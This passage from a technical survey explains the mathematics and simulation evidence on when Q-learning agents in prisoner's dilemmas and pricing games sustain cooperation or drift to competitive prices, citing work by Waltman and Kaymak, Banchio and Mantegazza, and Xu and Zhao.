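The temptation payoff T does not appear in the condition. How often a cooperating learner tries defection depends on its recorded Q-value for defection, which is 3, and by the time it receives the actual payoff of 14, cooperation is already ending. Raising T from 14 to 19 would therefore not change the prediction. Raising P from 3 to 3.5 would reverse it, because a learner would then lose 6.5 by leaving cooperation and 7 by leaving defection.

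With costs as close as 7 and 6, cooperation dominates only at very low temperatures. At τ = 0.5, a spell of cooperation lasts about 600,000 rounds on average and a spell of defection about 160,000, so the pair cooperates about 79% of the time. At τ = 0.2, it cooperates almost 99% of the time, but a pair that starts out defecting takes about ten trillion rounds to begin cooperating.

### Learning rates below 1

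Waltman and Kaymak tested the condition in simulations of 500,000 rounds, during which the temperature fell from 10 to about 0.5. They ran 50 pairs of Boltzmann learners for each combination of payoffs and learning rate, always with T = 10 and S = 0. The four columns on the right show how many pairs had both learners cooperating in the final round.

| R | P | Cost of leaving cooperation | Cost of leaving defection | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
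|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, the results are close to the theorem's predictions. Almost every pair cooperated in the two games where the condition holds, and none did where it fails. In the game with equal costs, 10 pairs cooperated, whereas a third of the pairs would be about 17.

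Lowering the learning rate made cooperation harder for Boltzmann learners but easier for ε-greedy ones. With R = 9 and P = 2 at α = 0.05, only one Boltzmann pair cooperated, compared with 13 ε-greedy pairs. Boltzmann exploration produced less cooperation than uniform exploration in this case, although Xu and Zhao write that exploration of this kind "inherently favors collusive outcomes".

As with ε-greedy learners, a low learning rate makes defection harder to leave, because most of the gain from one round of joint cooperation fades before the next. In the game with R = 9 and P = 2 at α = 0.05, Q(C) takes five rounds of joint cooperation to rise from 0 to above 2, and at τ = 0.5 each learner initially cooperates alone about 55 times for every time both cooperate. Once both learners are cooperating, each lone defection raises the defector's Q(D), which narrows the gap between Q(C) and Q(D)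 and makes another defection more likely, so cooperation becomes easier to leave.

Even where cooperation emerged at α = 0.05, with R = 9 and P = 1, some pairs took a long time to reach it. Waltman and Kaymak concluded that lower learning rates seem to require a stricter condition on the payoffs.

Dolgopolov gives the exact condition as a formula relating the learning rate to the payoffs. Xu and Zhao leave Boltzmann exploration out of their theorem on games with many prices because the analysis becomes much more complex with more than two actions.

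### Players who explore less when they earn more

A Boltzmann learner's exploration depends on the difference between its Q-values, not on their overall level, so a learner with Q-values of 10 and 3 explores as often as one with Q-values of 110 and 103. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players whose exploration does depend on the level of their payoffs.

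These players know how payoffs depend on everyone's actions, so they are not Q-learners. Each holds a belief about the other players' strategies and calculates a nearly optimal reply to it.

Play proceeds in long blocks called epochs, during which nobody changes strategy and each player collects possibly noisy signals of what the others do. At the end of an epoch, each player decides at random whether to test its belief against these signals. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but explores with probability

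ξ^f(V)

by drawing a new belief anyway. V is the discounted payoff the player expects under its current belief, f is a positive, increasing function, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that goes to zero in the limit. The higher a player's expected payoff, the less often it explores.

In this model, an exploratory move has resistance f(V), and moves with higher resistance are less likely. When every player's belief is accurate enough to pass its test, the easiest way to leave that state is for the player with the lowest f(V) to explore. Wang and Wu assume that this player can always draw a wrong belief that leads to behaviour none of the other players expected. Every belief then fails its test, everyone draws again, and the group can reach any other state with accurate beliefs without further resistance. Since all these states are equally easy to reach, the ones that last longest are those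 with the highest resistance to leaving.

Wang and Wu's first theorem follows from this. The stochastically stable states are the states with accurate beliefs in which the lowest f(V) among the players is as high as possible. Suppose there are two such states, one giving two players expected payoffs of 8 and 4 and the other giving them 6 and 5, and that f(V) = V for both. Leaving the first costs 4 and leaving the second costs 5, so the second is selected even though its total payoff is lower. (If the players have different functions, selection can favour a player who explores more readily.)

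Because the players' beliefs are accurate and their replies are nearly optimal, every selected state is also an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma between players without memory, the only such state is mutual defection. Boltzmann Q-learners can cooperate in that game because they never have to correct their outdated estimate of the payoff from defecting. Wang and Wu's players can keep cooperating only if they remember enough of the past to punish a defector.

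The main application is therefore repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. After each round, all firms see a noisy public signal of everyone's output, and they remember the last L signals. Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum payoff, calculated under the firms' beliefs, because a firm that remembers L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one and behave as before.

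Wang and Wu then prove that every stochastically stable state is collusive, meaning that even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm earns in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The result requires patient firms with long memories, accurate signals and suitably chosen learning parameters. All firms must also use the same f, and some combination of outputs must give every firm more than the one-shot equilibrium does. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. When equal production also maximises joint profit, that maximum is the monopoly level.

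The proof requires only one good collusive equilibrium. In Wang and Wu's construction, the firms restrict output until a signal reveals a deviation, and then return to the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose a firm earns 10 per round by restricting output, 8 in the one-shot equilibrium, and 13 in the round when it deviates. Two rounds of punishment then deter a sufficiently patient firm, because it would gain 3 by deviating and lose 4 during the punishment. If such an equilibrium exists, selection can only settle on states whose lowest payoff is at least about as high as that equilibrium's. Playing the one-shot equilibrium forever is also an equilibrium, but it does not last because its lower payoffs make firms explore more.

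Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, which few pricing programs would meet. The firms must have a model of the market, start and end their epochs together, and be able to restart the game to collect data on its opening rounds. The number of possible histories also grows rapidly with L. Like the theorems on Q-learning, the result describes a limit and leaves open how many epochs the firms would need to approach it.

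### How much depends on the exploration rule

One objection is that these theorems predict little until we know how the players explore. Bergin and Lipman (1996) gave this objection a general form in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. By choosing suitable small mutation rates for each state, a theorist can bring long-run behaviour as close as desired to any long-run distribution that the process allows without mutations, not only to strict Nash equilibria.

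In their example, everyone earns 8 if all choose action 1 and 6 if all choose action 2. Action 2 is safer, and it becomes the best reply once about 40% of the others choose it. About 40% of the population must therefore mutate to leave the state in which all choose action 1, compared with about 60% to leave the other state. With equal mutation rates, the population ends up at action 2. But people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. If the mutation rate is ε near action 2 and ε to the power a near action 1, any a above about 1.5 makes action 1 the long-run outcome in a large population.

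Payoff-sensitive exploration can also select cooperation in ε-greedy learners at α = 1. If each learner explores at rate ε when its greedy action is defection, but at the much lower rate kε² when it is cooperation, the pair leaves cooperation with a probability of about kε² per round and leaves defection with probability ε²/4. With k = 1/4, the pair spends half its time in each state. With k = 1/36, it cooperates 90% of the time, and other values of k produce any other split.

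Bergin and Lipman wanted theorists to explain why mutations occur instead of assuming a rate. That is difficult for a biological or human population, but a learning program's exploration rule is written in its code. A regulator who can read the code can work out which theorem, if any, applies, which an economist can't do from prices alone.

Not every detail of the rule matters either. Bergin and Lipman note that multiplying the mutation rate in each state by a different constant leaves the selected states unchanged. To change which states are selected, exploration has to become rare at different speeds in different states, as it does under the Boltzmann rule. In Wang and Wu's model, any strictly increasing f shared by all players selects the same states. But the direction of the effect matters, because if players explored less when they earned less, the same reasoning would favour states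 in which the best-off player earns as little as possible.

Another reply is to derive the mutation rates from the players' own incentives. Weibull and van Damme (1999), in *Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, assume that players can make mistakes rarer by taking more care. This supports the predictions that Kandori, Mailath and Rob obtained with equal mutation rates and, under certain regularity conditions, Young's. In a symmetric two-action coordination game, a mistake loses a player more payoff in the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to upset, so players make fewer mistakes there. Weibull and van Damme caution that this intuition does not apply to asymmetric games or other dynamics. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that their result comes from players attending to payoff losses when they choose mutation rates, not from the cost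 of taking care.

Sensitivity to payoff losses affects Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma differently, because a learner may be wrong about what it would lose. In the example, a cooperating Boltzmann learner behaves as if it would lose 7 by defecting, when it would actually gain 4. Its reluctance to explore protects cooperation only because its Q-value for defection is out of date, and it would defect readily if it explored according to the true payoffs.

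Firms may also choose their algorithms for the profits they bring. *Learned Collusion* (2023) models this choice by letting each player bias the rule that turns its Q-values into actions, and then looks for biases that are in equilibrium with each other. In the equilibria selected, each player adopts a bias that produces persistent cooperation whatever the initial conditions, even when rewards are random. The scope for cooperation is much broader than in Banchio and Mantegazza's model, where players cannot choose a bias. If firms do choose this way, the decision rule is no longer an arbitrary assumption, but the prediction depends on how they arrive at their choice. *Learned Collusion* obtains a single prediction by starting with players who respond only loosely to differences in payoff and gradually making their responses more precise, as long as the process remains stable.

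## Differential-equation models of small learning steps

The proofs about rare exploration fix the learning rate α and let the exploration rate ε shrink towards zero, whereas differential-equation models fix ε and let α shrink towards zero. At α = 0.001, a Q-value takes about 700 updates to move halfway to a new level, and over that many updates the random moves of both learners largely average out. As α approaches zero, the Q-values follow a smooth, non-random path that a differential equation can describe. These models predict that two ε-greedy learners can keep cooperating indefinitely, and that they cooperate more when they explore less.

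### Expected motion when both learners prefer cooperation

To find the path, one calculates the average change in a learner's Q-values per round. Suppose cooperation is the greedy action for both learners. Each then cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. A learner that cooperates receives R if its opponent cooperates too, which has probability 1 − ε/2, and S if the opponent explores by defecting, which has probability ε/2. The update closes a fraction α of the gap between Q(C) and this payoff plus δQ(C). Multiplying the average gap by α and by the probability of cooperating gives

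dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [(1 − ε/2)R + (ε/2)S − (1 − δ)Q(C)],

where t counts rounds. The learner defects with probability ε/2, so the same steps give

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) [(1 − ε/2)T + (ε/2)P + δQ(C) − Q(D)].

The other learner's Q-values obey the same two equations. In the example game (T = 14, R = 10, P = 3 and S = 0), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, they become

dQ(C)/dt = 0.95α [9.5 − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = 0.05α [13.45 − Q(D)].

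Q(C) quickly approaches 9.5, while Q(D) rises slowly towards 13.45. At α = 0.05, Q(D) takes about 390 rounds to rise from 3 to 9.5. The two Q-values are then equal, and these equations stop applying because defection is about to become the greedy action.

### The jump where preferences switch

When defection is the greedy action for both learners, each updates Q(D) in 95% of rounds and Q(C) in only 5%, and the payoffs come from an opponent that mostly defects:

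dQ(C)/dt = 0.05α [0.5 − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = 0.95α [3.55 − Q(D)].

The motion changes abruptly at the boundary between the two regions because the greedy action depends only on which action has the higher Q-value. The table gives the speeds on either side of the boundary when all four Q-values are close to 9.5.

| Greedy action of both learners | Change in Q(C) per round | Change in Q(D) per round |
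|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 0 | +0.20α |
| **Defection** | −0.45α | −5.65α |

While both learners cooperate, Q(D) rises slowly until it overtakes Q(C). Once both defect, Q(D) falls almost 30 times as fast as it rose, and cooperation becomes the greedy action again. The Q-values stay on the boundary where they are equal because the flow on each side pushes them back to it. Mathematicians call this sliding, and A. F. Filippov's standard method for calculating it mixes the two flows in the proportion that keeps the Q-values equal. In the example, both Q-values settle at about 9.48, and cooperation is the greedy action about 97% of the time.

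The flow also has a resting point at mutual defection, with Q(C) = 0.5 and Q(D) = 3.55. The flow is deterministic, so a pair that reaches this point stays there. The starting Q-values determine which of the two resting points a pair approaches, whereas in the theory of rare exploration they do not affect the long-run outcome.

### Early versions

Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration*, gave equations of this type for learners with δ = 0. They weighted each Q-value's rate of change by the probability of taking the action. In their prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and ε = 0.4, one learner started with cooperation as its greedy action and the other with defection. The cooperator switched after about 20 rounds and both ended up defecting, as did the median of 5,000 simulated runs. For two learners with equal Q-values,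 the equations have no cooperative resting point in this game at ε = 0.4, but they have one at ε = 0.1.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, applied the approach to all two-player, two-action games and found lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, their learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. After a period of mutual cooperation, one learner began to defect, which lowered the other's Q-values. The exploited learner eventually defected too, and then both returned to cooperation. This cycle recurred but never repeated exactly, and Wunder and colleagues classify the motion as chaotic.

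Wunder and colleagues found that some starting values lead to permanent defection, and that from the others each spell of cooperation lasts for a time proportional to 1/ε. In those cases, cooperation takes up almost all of play as ε approaches zero. Dolgopolov's theorem instead predicts that the learners will almost always defect in the same limit.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza explain how cooperation survives in such models. In their game, each player has two dollars and either invests them in a shared pool or keeps them. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players divide it equally whether or not they invested. Investing is cooperation, so R = 2g, T = 2 + g, P = 2 and S = g. A player always gains 2 − g by defecting, so the temptation is small when g is close to 2.

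In the simulations, the learners defected most of the time only when g was low. At higher values of g, they usually cooperated, with short, irregular spells of defection. These spells resemble punishment in a cartel, but the learners are stateless and so cannot punish.

Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. During cooperation, each learner's occasional defections earn high payoffs, so its Q(D) gradually rises. When one learner's Q(D) overtakes its Q(C), it begins to defect. The other now receives the sucker payoff for cooperating and soon defects too. Mutual defection yields low payoffs, so Q(D) falls quickly for both. Q(C) hardly changes because the learners now rarely cooperate, so it still reflects the payoffs from when both were cooperating. Q(D) soon falls below Q(C), and the two learners return to cooperation almost together.

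The error persists because both learners return to cooperation at nearly the same time. A learner that returned alone would repeatedly receive S, and its Q(C) would fall. When both return together, each receives R, which seems to confirm the old estimate. The learners explore independently and do not communicate, but their Q-values move together because each learner's payoffs depend on the other's actions.

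Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the problem to unequal speeds of learning. A cooperating learner updates Q(C) with probability 1 − ε/2 each round but Q(D) with probability only ε/2. They prove that if a learner updates all its estimates at the same speed, as under synchronous updating, its flow leads to the dominant strategy in any game that has one. The proof covers a broad class of learning algorithms besides Q-learning.

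Coupling can also lead sellers or bidders to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers bidding for three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned to stay out of the auction for its rival's brand. This doubled each one's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. The arrangement broke down from time to time and then re-formed, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma.

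### The exploration threshold

If both learners start with the same Q-values, the flow keeps them equal forever, and the four equations reduce to two. Banchio and Mantegazza solve this symmetric case exactly. A cooperative resting point exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At or above this threshold, every starting point leads to mutual defection. More exploration makes Q(D) rise faster during cooperation and Q(C) fall faster during defection, so the learners find out sooner that cooperating with a defector yields a low reward.

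They also derive the share of time that the learners spend cooperating at the resting point. After simplification, it is

share = ½ + √(1 − εg(1 − ε/2)/(g − 1)) / (2(1 − ε)).

The share approaches 1 as ε approaches zero. As ε rises to the threshold, the expression under the square root falls to zero and the share falls to one half. Above the threshold, the cooperative resting point no longer exists. The discount factor δ appears in neither formula, because it rescales the Q-values without changing how they compare at the resting point.

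| g | Gain from defecting | Threshold for ε | Predicted share of cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 0.1 or lower, far below most of these thresholds. The drawback of raising ε above them is that learners would often take the action they rate lower. At ε = 0.67, they do so in a third of all rounds.

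*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for the donation game, in which a player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. The condition is ε < 1 − √(c/b). The thresholds match because investing in Banchio and Mantegazza's game costs the investor 2 − g and gives the other player g. The game of Wunder and colleagues also has this form, with c = 1 and b = 3. Its threshold is about 0.42, well above the ε of 0.1 that produced their chaotic cooperation. Geng and colleagues attribute this kind of cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defection remains the better action throughout.

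The exact solution assumes that the learners start with equal Q-values. Without this assumption, Banchio and Mantegazza find that the flow is chaotic and has no resting point where both learners' Q-values are tied. The Q-values are still close to such a tie over 90% of the time, and the formula for the share of cooperation fits their simulations well at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

The convergence theorem shows that as updates become smaller and more frequent, the learners' Q-values stay close to the flow for any fixed length of time, provided the path remains inside a region where the greedy actions do not change. The theorem does not cover the cooperative resting point, which lies on the edge between two such regions, so the evidence that real learners stay near it comes mainly from simulations.

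### Testing the model at other settings

Xu and Zhao ran such simulations over a wider range of settings in the same game. They recorded how often cooperation was the greedy action during the last fifth of each run. A run lasted 500/(αε) rounds. With α = 0.05, that is 100,000 rounds at ε = 0.1 and a billion at ε = 0.00001, so each learner made about 5,000 exploratory moves at either rate.

They first cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, keeping α at 0.05 and δ at 0.99. The formula predicts that cooperation will rise to nearly 100% and appear even when g is barely above 1. Instead, the cooperation rate fell for g up to 1.6, and cooperation emerged only when g was about 1.6 or higher.

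With ε back at 0.1, Xu and Zhao cut δ from 0.99 to 0.01. This substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6, though it should have made no difference. Finally, they cut α from 0.05 to 0.005 at ε = 0.00001. Cooperation became harder to sustain and emerged only when g was about 1.8 or more, even though a model built on small learning steps might be expected to do better with smaller steps.

Xu and Zhao attribute the failures to the way the model averages the learners' moves. In a real round, one learner may defect while the other cooperates, which raises the first learner's Q(D) and lowers the second's Q(C). The flow replaces this event with its average, in which both learners defect a little and both lose a little. Two learners that start equal then stay equal. With real updates, one learner can by chance explore more than the other, and the difference can build up.

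The difference matters because, as in the earlier tables for α = 0.5, the pair returned to cooperation after an exploratory defection when both learners' Q(D) had risen, but settled into mutual defection when only one learner's had.

Inequality between the learners doesn't end cooperation by itself. In Wunder and colleagues' model, learners with unequal Q-values still cooperated most of the time at ε = 0.1. The rate of exploration relative to the speed of learning also matters, because it determines how much averaging takes place.

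A rough measure is the number of exploratory moves the opponent makes while a learner's Q-value adjusts. Under steady play, the greedy action's Q-value takes about 1/(α(1 − δ)) rounds to adjust, and the opponent makes an exploratory move in a fraction ε/2 of those rounds.

| α | ε | δ | Adjustment time in rounds | Opponent's exploratory moves in that time | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
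| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 2,000 | 100 | over a wide range of g |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | much lower for g up to 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 2,000 | 0.01 | only from g of about 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 20,000 | 0.1 | only from g of about 1.8 |

In the first row, a Q-value reflects an average over about 100 exploratory moves, and the flow describes learning reasonably well. In the last two rows, greedy play usually settles completely before the next exploratory move, as the proofs about rare exploration assume. Joint exploration, which learners need to escape defection in those proofs, also almost disappears. At α = 0.05, a run contains about 250 joint exploratory moves at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.00001 only about one run in 40 contains any.

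By this measure, the last comparison does not test the flow model in its intended range, because even at α = 0.005 the learning rate is 500 times the exploration rate. The result does show that the model may not apply even when α looks small.

### Two limits in opposite orders

The two theories make different predictions because they take the same two limits in opposite orders. The flow model first takes α to zero at a fixed ε. If ε then goes to zero, the predicted share of cooperation at the resting point rises to 1. The theory of rare exploration first takes ε to zero at a fixed α, and the share falls to 0. This holds for every positive α, so shrinking α afterwards doesn't change the result.

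Many simple expressions have limits that depend on which variable goes to zero first. For example, ε/(ε + α) approaches 1 if the learning rate α goes to zero first and 0 if the exploration rate ε does. When both are small but positive, as in any actual program, its value depends on their ratio. Likewise, we can't tell whether a pair of learners will cooperate just from knowing that both rates are small.

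The theories also cover different time spans. Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem covers a fixed stretch of the flow, which corresponds to more rounds as α shrinks but always a finite number. The theory of rare exploration has no limit on the number of rounds. Cooperation could therefore last throughout the period the theorem covers and still break down later.

Geng and colleagues show that averaging can greatly delay such a change. Their learners collect a batch of rounds before each update, and the random part of the motion shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. In the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, the rate at which learners switch between the two falls exponentially as the batch grows. If cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma responds similarly, smaller learning steps at a fixed ε could make it last extremely long,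 even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game.

The flow model predicts runs of ordinary length better than the theory of rare exploration does when learners explore often and their Q-values change slowly, as with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.99. With ε held at 0.1, the flow model becomes more reliable as α falls. The theory of rare exploration applies when learners settle between exploratory moves and the run is long enough to include many such moves, as with ε = 0.00001 over a billion rounds. Neither is dependable between these two cases, where about one exploratory move occurs in the time a learner's Q-values take to adjust.

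A program that gradually lowers ε while keeping α fixed passes from the first range to the second. It may start by exploring often enough to sustain coupled cooperation, then stop exploring before the slower breakdown can happen.

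## Simulations of how long cooperation lasts before defection takes over

Stateless ε-greedy sellers with a low exploration rate end up at the lowest price if they play for long enough, but simulated sellers often stop far above it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two stateless sellers with a unit cost of 2 and customers willing to pay up to 10. The highest one-shot Nash equilibrium price was 2.13, but sellers that never explored settled at a median price of 8.39. Asker and colleagues also let sellers explore for 10,000 rounds before switching exploration off. At the highest exploration setting, where each seller still chose at random in 40% of rounds at the end of that period, the median price fell only to 4.15, and at least one pair settled at 10.

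Ellison's test shows that the expected wait for defection is of order 1/ε for any learning rate and discount factor, but it does not determine the constant that multiplies 1/ε. In simulations, Xu and Zhao found that this constant ranges from a few hundred to several billion.

### Simulating trillions of rounds

In Xu and Zhao's market, two sellers with no costs choose among 100 evenly spaced prices from 0.1 to 1. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and sellers with equal prices split it. The only one-shot Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 0.1.

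Xu and Zhao fixed ε at 10⁻¹⁰, so each seller explores about once in ten billion rounds. They used this interval, 1/ε rounds, as their unit of time and measured how many units a pair needs to reach the equilibrium and stay there. A convergence time of 1,000 units means ten trillion rounds. The program can skip rounds because play is deterministic between exploratory moves. Once both sellers have settled on a price, it uses a formula to compute their Q-values at the next exploratory move. Xu and Zhao averaged the convergence time over 100 runs for each setting.

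Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ hardly changed the convergence time measured in units of 1/ε rounds. Greedy play still settles between exploratory moves, and the sellers almost never explore together, so only the number of exploratory moves matters. When both sellers explored at random, the median convergence time across settings was about 1,700 units. At ε = 10⁻⁵, that is 170 million rounds, or more than five years if the sellers set a new price every second.

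Some critics think Q-learning is too slow to pose a credible threat of collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses this objection with faster learners that use function approximation, which estimates many values with one formula instead of storing each in a table. But slow learning also delays the return to competition once prices are high.

Two features of the design lengthen the measured times. All Q-values start at the highest discounted profit a seller could earn, which makes the equilibrium harder to reach. A run ends only when the Q-value of every price above 0.1 has fallen below the discounted profit from sharing the market at 0.1. A pair might charge low prices long before then, so the convergence time doesn't measure how long customers pay high prices.

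### Why exploration both breaks and protects high prices

Suppose both sellers charge 0.8, so each earns 0.4 per round, and one explores. Of the 100 prices it might pick, 43 lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and any of these wins the whole market and earns more than 0.4. A profitable undercut raises the Q-value of the lower price and can start a round of price cutting. The price cutting reduces exaggerated Q-values, which brings the pair closer to the equilibrium even if prices later rebound.

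The 33 prices below 0.4 also win the market, but they earn less than the seller was already making. Trying one of them still tends to inflate its Q-value. In the earlier example with δ = 0.9, trying a price of 0.2 moved its Q-value towards 3.8, although a seller that always charged 0.2 would earn at most 2. If price cutting had brought this Q-value down to 2, a single exploratory move at α = 0.15 would raise it to 2.27. The seller may then have to adopt that price again, and lose money on it, to correct the error.

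The other 22 alternatives are above 0.8 and win no sales. Xu and Zhao give exploration above the shared price as an example of a move that can leave the pair the same distance from the equilibrium.

In a simulation with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.8, Xu and Zhao let only one seller explore. The other seller's lowest Q-value fell steadily until the pair reached the equilibrium. When both sellers explored, this Q-value repeatedly rose, which delayed convergence.

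Stopping just one seller from trying unprofitable prices is enough to bring both down to 0.1, because that seller's exaggerated Q-values can then only shrink. Eventually 0.1 is the only price that still has a high Q-value, and the seller charges it whatever its rival does. The rival earns nothing at any higher price, so it also drops to 0.1.

### A random walk towards the equilibrium

Xu and Zhao approximate this process by a random walk along a line. The pair starts at position 0, far from the equilibrium, and finishes at position L, the equilibrium. At each step it moves one place forward with probability p, moves one place back with probability q, and otherwise stays put. It cannot move back from 0. The expected number of steps from 0 to L is

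H = L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] × [(q/p)^L − 1] if p ≠ q,

H = L(L + 1)/(2p) if p = q.

The formula adds up the expected time for each advance. Moving from 0 to 1 takes 1/p steps on average. Each later advance takes an average of 1/p steps plus q/p times the expected time of the previous advance, because the walk may fall back and have to repeat the previous one.

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the first three advances take 5, 7.5 and 8.75 steps, or 21.25 in total. No advance takes more than 10 steps, however long the line is, so the total grows roughly in proportion to L. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the first three advances take 10, 30 and 70 steps, or 110 in total. Each advance takes more than twice as long as the one before, so the total grows exponentially.

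| L | p = 0.2, q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.15 | p = 0.1, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 40 | 110 |
| 10 | 90 | 367 | 20,360 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,400 | 21 million |
| 40 | 390 | 5,467 | 22 trillion |

Xu and Zhao call the difference p − q the drift. When the drift is positive, a longer line takes only moderately longer to cross, but when it is negative, even a fairly short line can take longer to cross than any simulation could run.

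### Restricting what the sellers try

To separate what a seller learns from greedy play and from exploration, Xu and Zhao rewrite the Q-learning update as

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α₁[payoff/(1 − δ) − Q(a)] + α₂[max Q − Q(a)],

where α₁ = α(1 − δ) and α₂ = αδ. The last bracket is zero when the seller plays its greedy action, so α₂ matters only for exploratory moves. It determines how strongly trying a price pulls its Q-value up towards the highest one. The other rate, α₁, determines how fast Q-values move towards the profits the seller actually earns.

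Xu and Zhao ran 960 combinations of α₁ and α₂ under four exploration rules. A seller could try any price at random, try only prices more profitable than its current one, try only the best response to its rival, or not explore. Pairing these rules gives nine profiles in which at least one seller explores, and four of them appear below.

| First seller tries | Second seller tries | Median convergence time | Longest recorded |
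|---|---|---|---|
| Any price | Any price | 1,700 | 6.1 billion |
| Any price | Profitable prices | 700 | 93,000 |
| Any price | Nothing | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| Profitable prices | Profitable prices | 600 | 120,000 |

None of the other five profiles took longer than about 120,000 units at any setting. The first row understates the delay because it omits 71 settings in which the pair still had not converged after roughly ten billion units, when Xu and Zhao stopped the runs.

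At the median, stopping one seller from exploring at random makes convergence slightly slower, because there are fewer exploratory moves. The restriction makes an enormous difference when α₁ is small and α₂ is large, where unrestricted pairs can take billions of units to converge. In the fitted random walk, the drift turns negative only when both sellers explore at random.

Xu and Zhao conclude that cycles of undercutting and rebound do not by themselves keep prices high. These cycles also occur when only one seller explores, but the two sellers still reach the equilibrium in a manageable time. This is good evidence against Banchio and Mantegazza's explanation when exploration is extremely rare, but weaker evidence at their own setting of ε = 0.1, where learners explore again before their Q-values have settled.

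### The discount factor and the learning rate

To fit the random walk to the convergence times, Xu and Zhao assume that L depends only on α₁, while p and q depend only on α₂ and the exploration rules. When both sellers explore at random, they find approximately

L = 0.116/α₁^1.56, p = 0.037 + 0.35α₂ and q = 0.031 + 0.61α₂.

A larger α₂ strengthens both effects of exploration, but it raises q faster than p. The drift turns negative once α₂ exceeds about 0.02.

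A higher discount factor δ slows convergence by lowering α₁, which lengthens the line, and raising α₂, which reduces the drift. At α = 0.15, the fitted relations give a line of about 7 places and a wait of about 600 units when δ = 0.5, 28 places and about 400,000 units when δ = 0.8, and 82 places and several trillion units when δ = 0.9. The last wait is far too long to check by simulation.

The effect of the learning rate is less regular, because lowering α reduces α₁ and α₂ together. The smaller α₁ lengthens the line, while the smaller α₂ improves the drift. The fitted relations give these approximate values for δ = 0.75:

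| α | L | Drift, p − q | Convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | −0.033 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 37 | −0.014 | 600,000 |
| 0.05 | 109 | −0.004 | 10 million |
| 0.02 | 458 | +0.002 | 200,000 |
| 0.005 | 4,000 | +0.005 | 800,000 |

As α falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the wait gets much longer because the line lengthens while the drift is still negative. Between 0.05 and 0.02, the drift turns positive, so the wait no longer grows exponentially with the line's length, L. The wait therefore drops sharply even though the line is four times as long. Below 0.02, the wait rises again because the line keeps lengthening while the drift increases little.

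In Xu and Zhao's simulations at δ = 0.75, the wait before defection takes over shows the same rise, fall and second rise as the learning rate α decreases. At δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the wait only grows. With a low discount factor, the drift changes sign at a higher learning rate, where the line is still short, so the change removes little exponential delay.

The fitted model accounts for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of convergence time, and its predictions match new simulations outside the range used to fit it. This supports the division into distance and drift, but it doesn't show that learners move along a line in equal steps. Xu and Zhao observe only the convergence times and choose L, p and q to reproduce them. In the actual simulations, some exploratory moves can undo much more progress than others, and the model reduces 200 Q-values to a single position. The fit is poor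 when one seller tries only best responses and the other never explores, because that process has too little randomness to resemble a random walk.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploratory defection against a cooperator is always profitable, but the gain can be so small that the defection has much the same effect as an unprofitable one.

Xu and Zhao used Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, in which the gain from defecting shrinks as the growth factor g approaches 2. At g = 1.87, the payoffs are T = 3.87, R = 3.74, P = 2 and S = 1.87. With δ = 0.99, settled cooperation gives Q(C) = 374, and a lone defection moves Q(D) towards 3.87 + 0.99 × 374 = 374.13. Suppose Q(D) starts at 200, the value of permanent mutual defection. At α = 0.005, it then takes about 1,400 lone defections for Q(D) to overtake Q(C), if nothing else changes.

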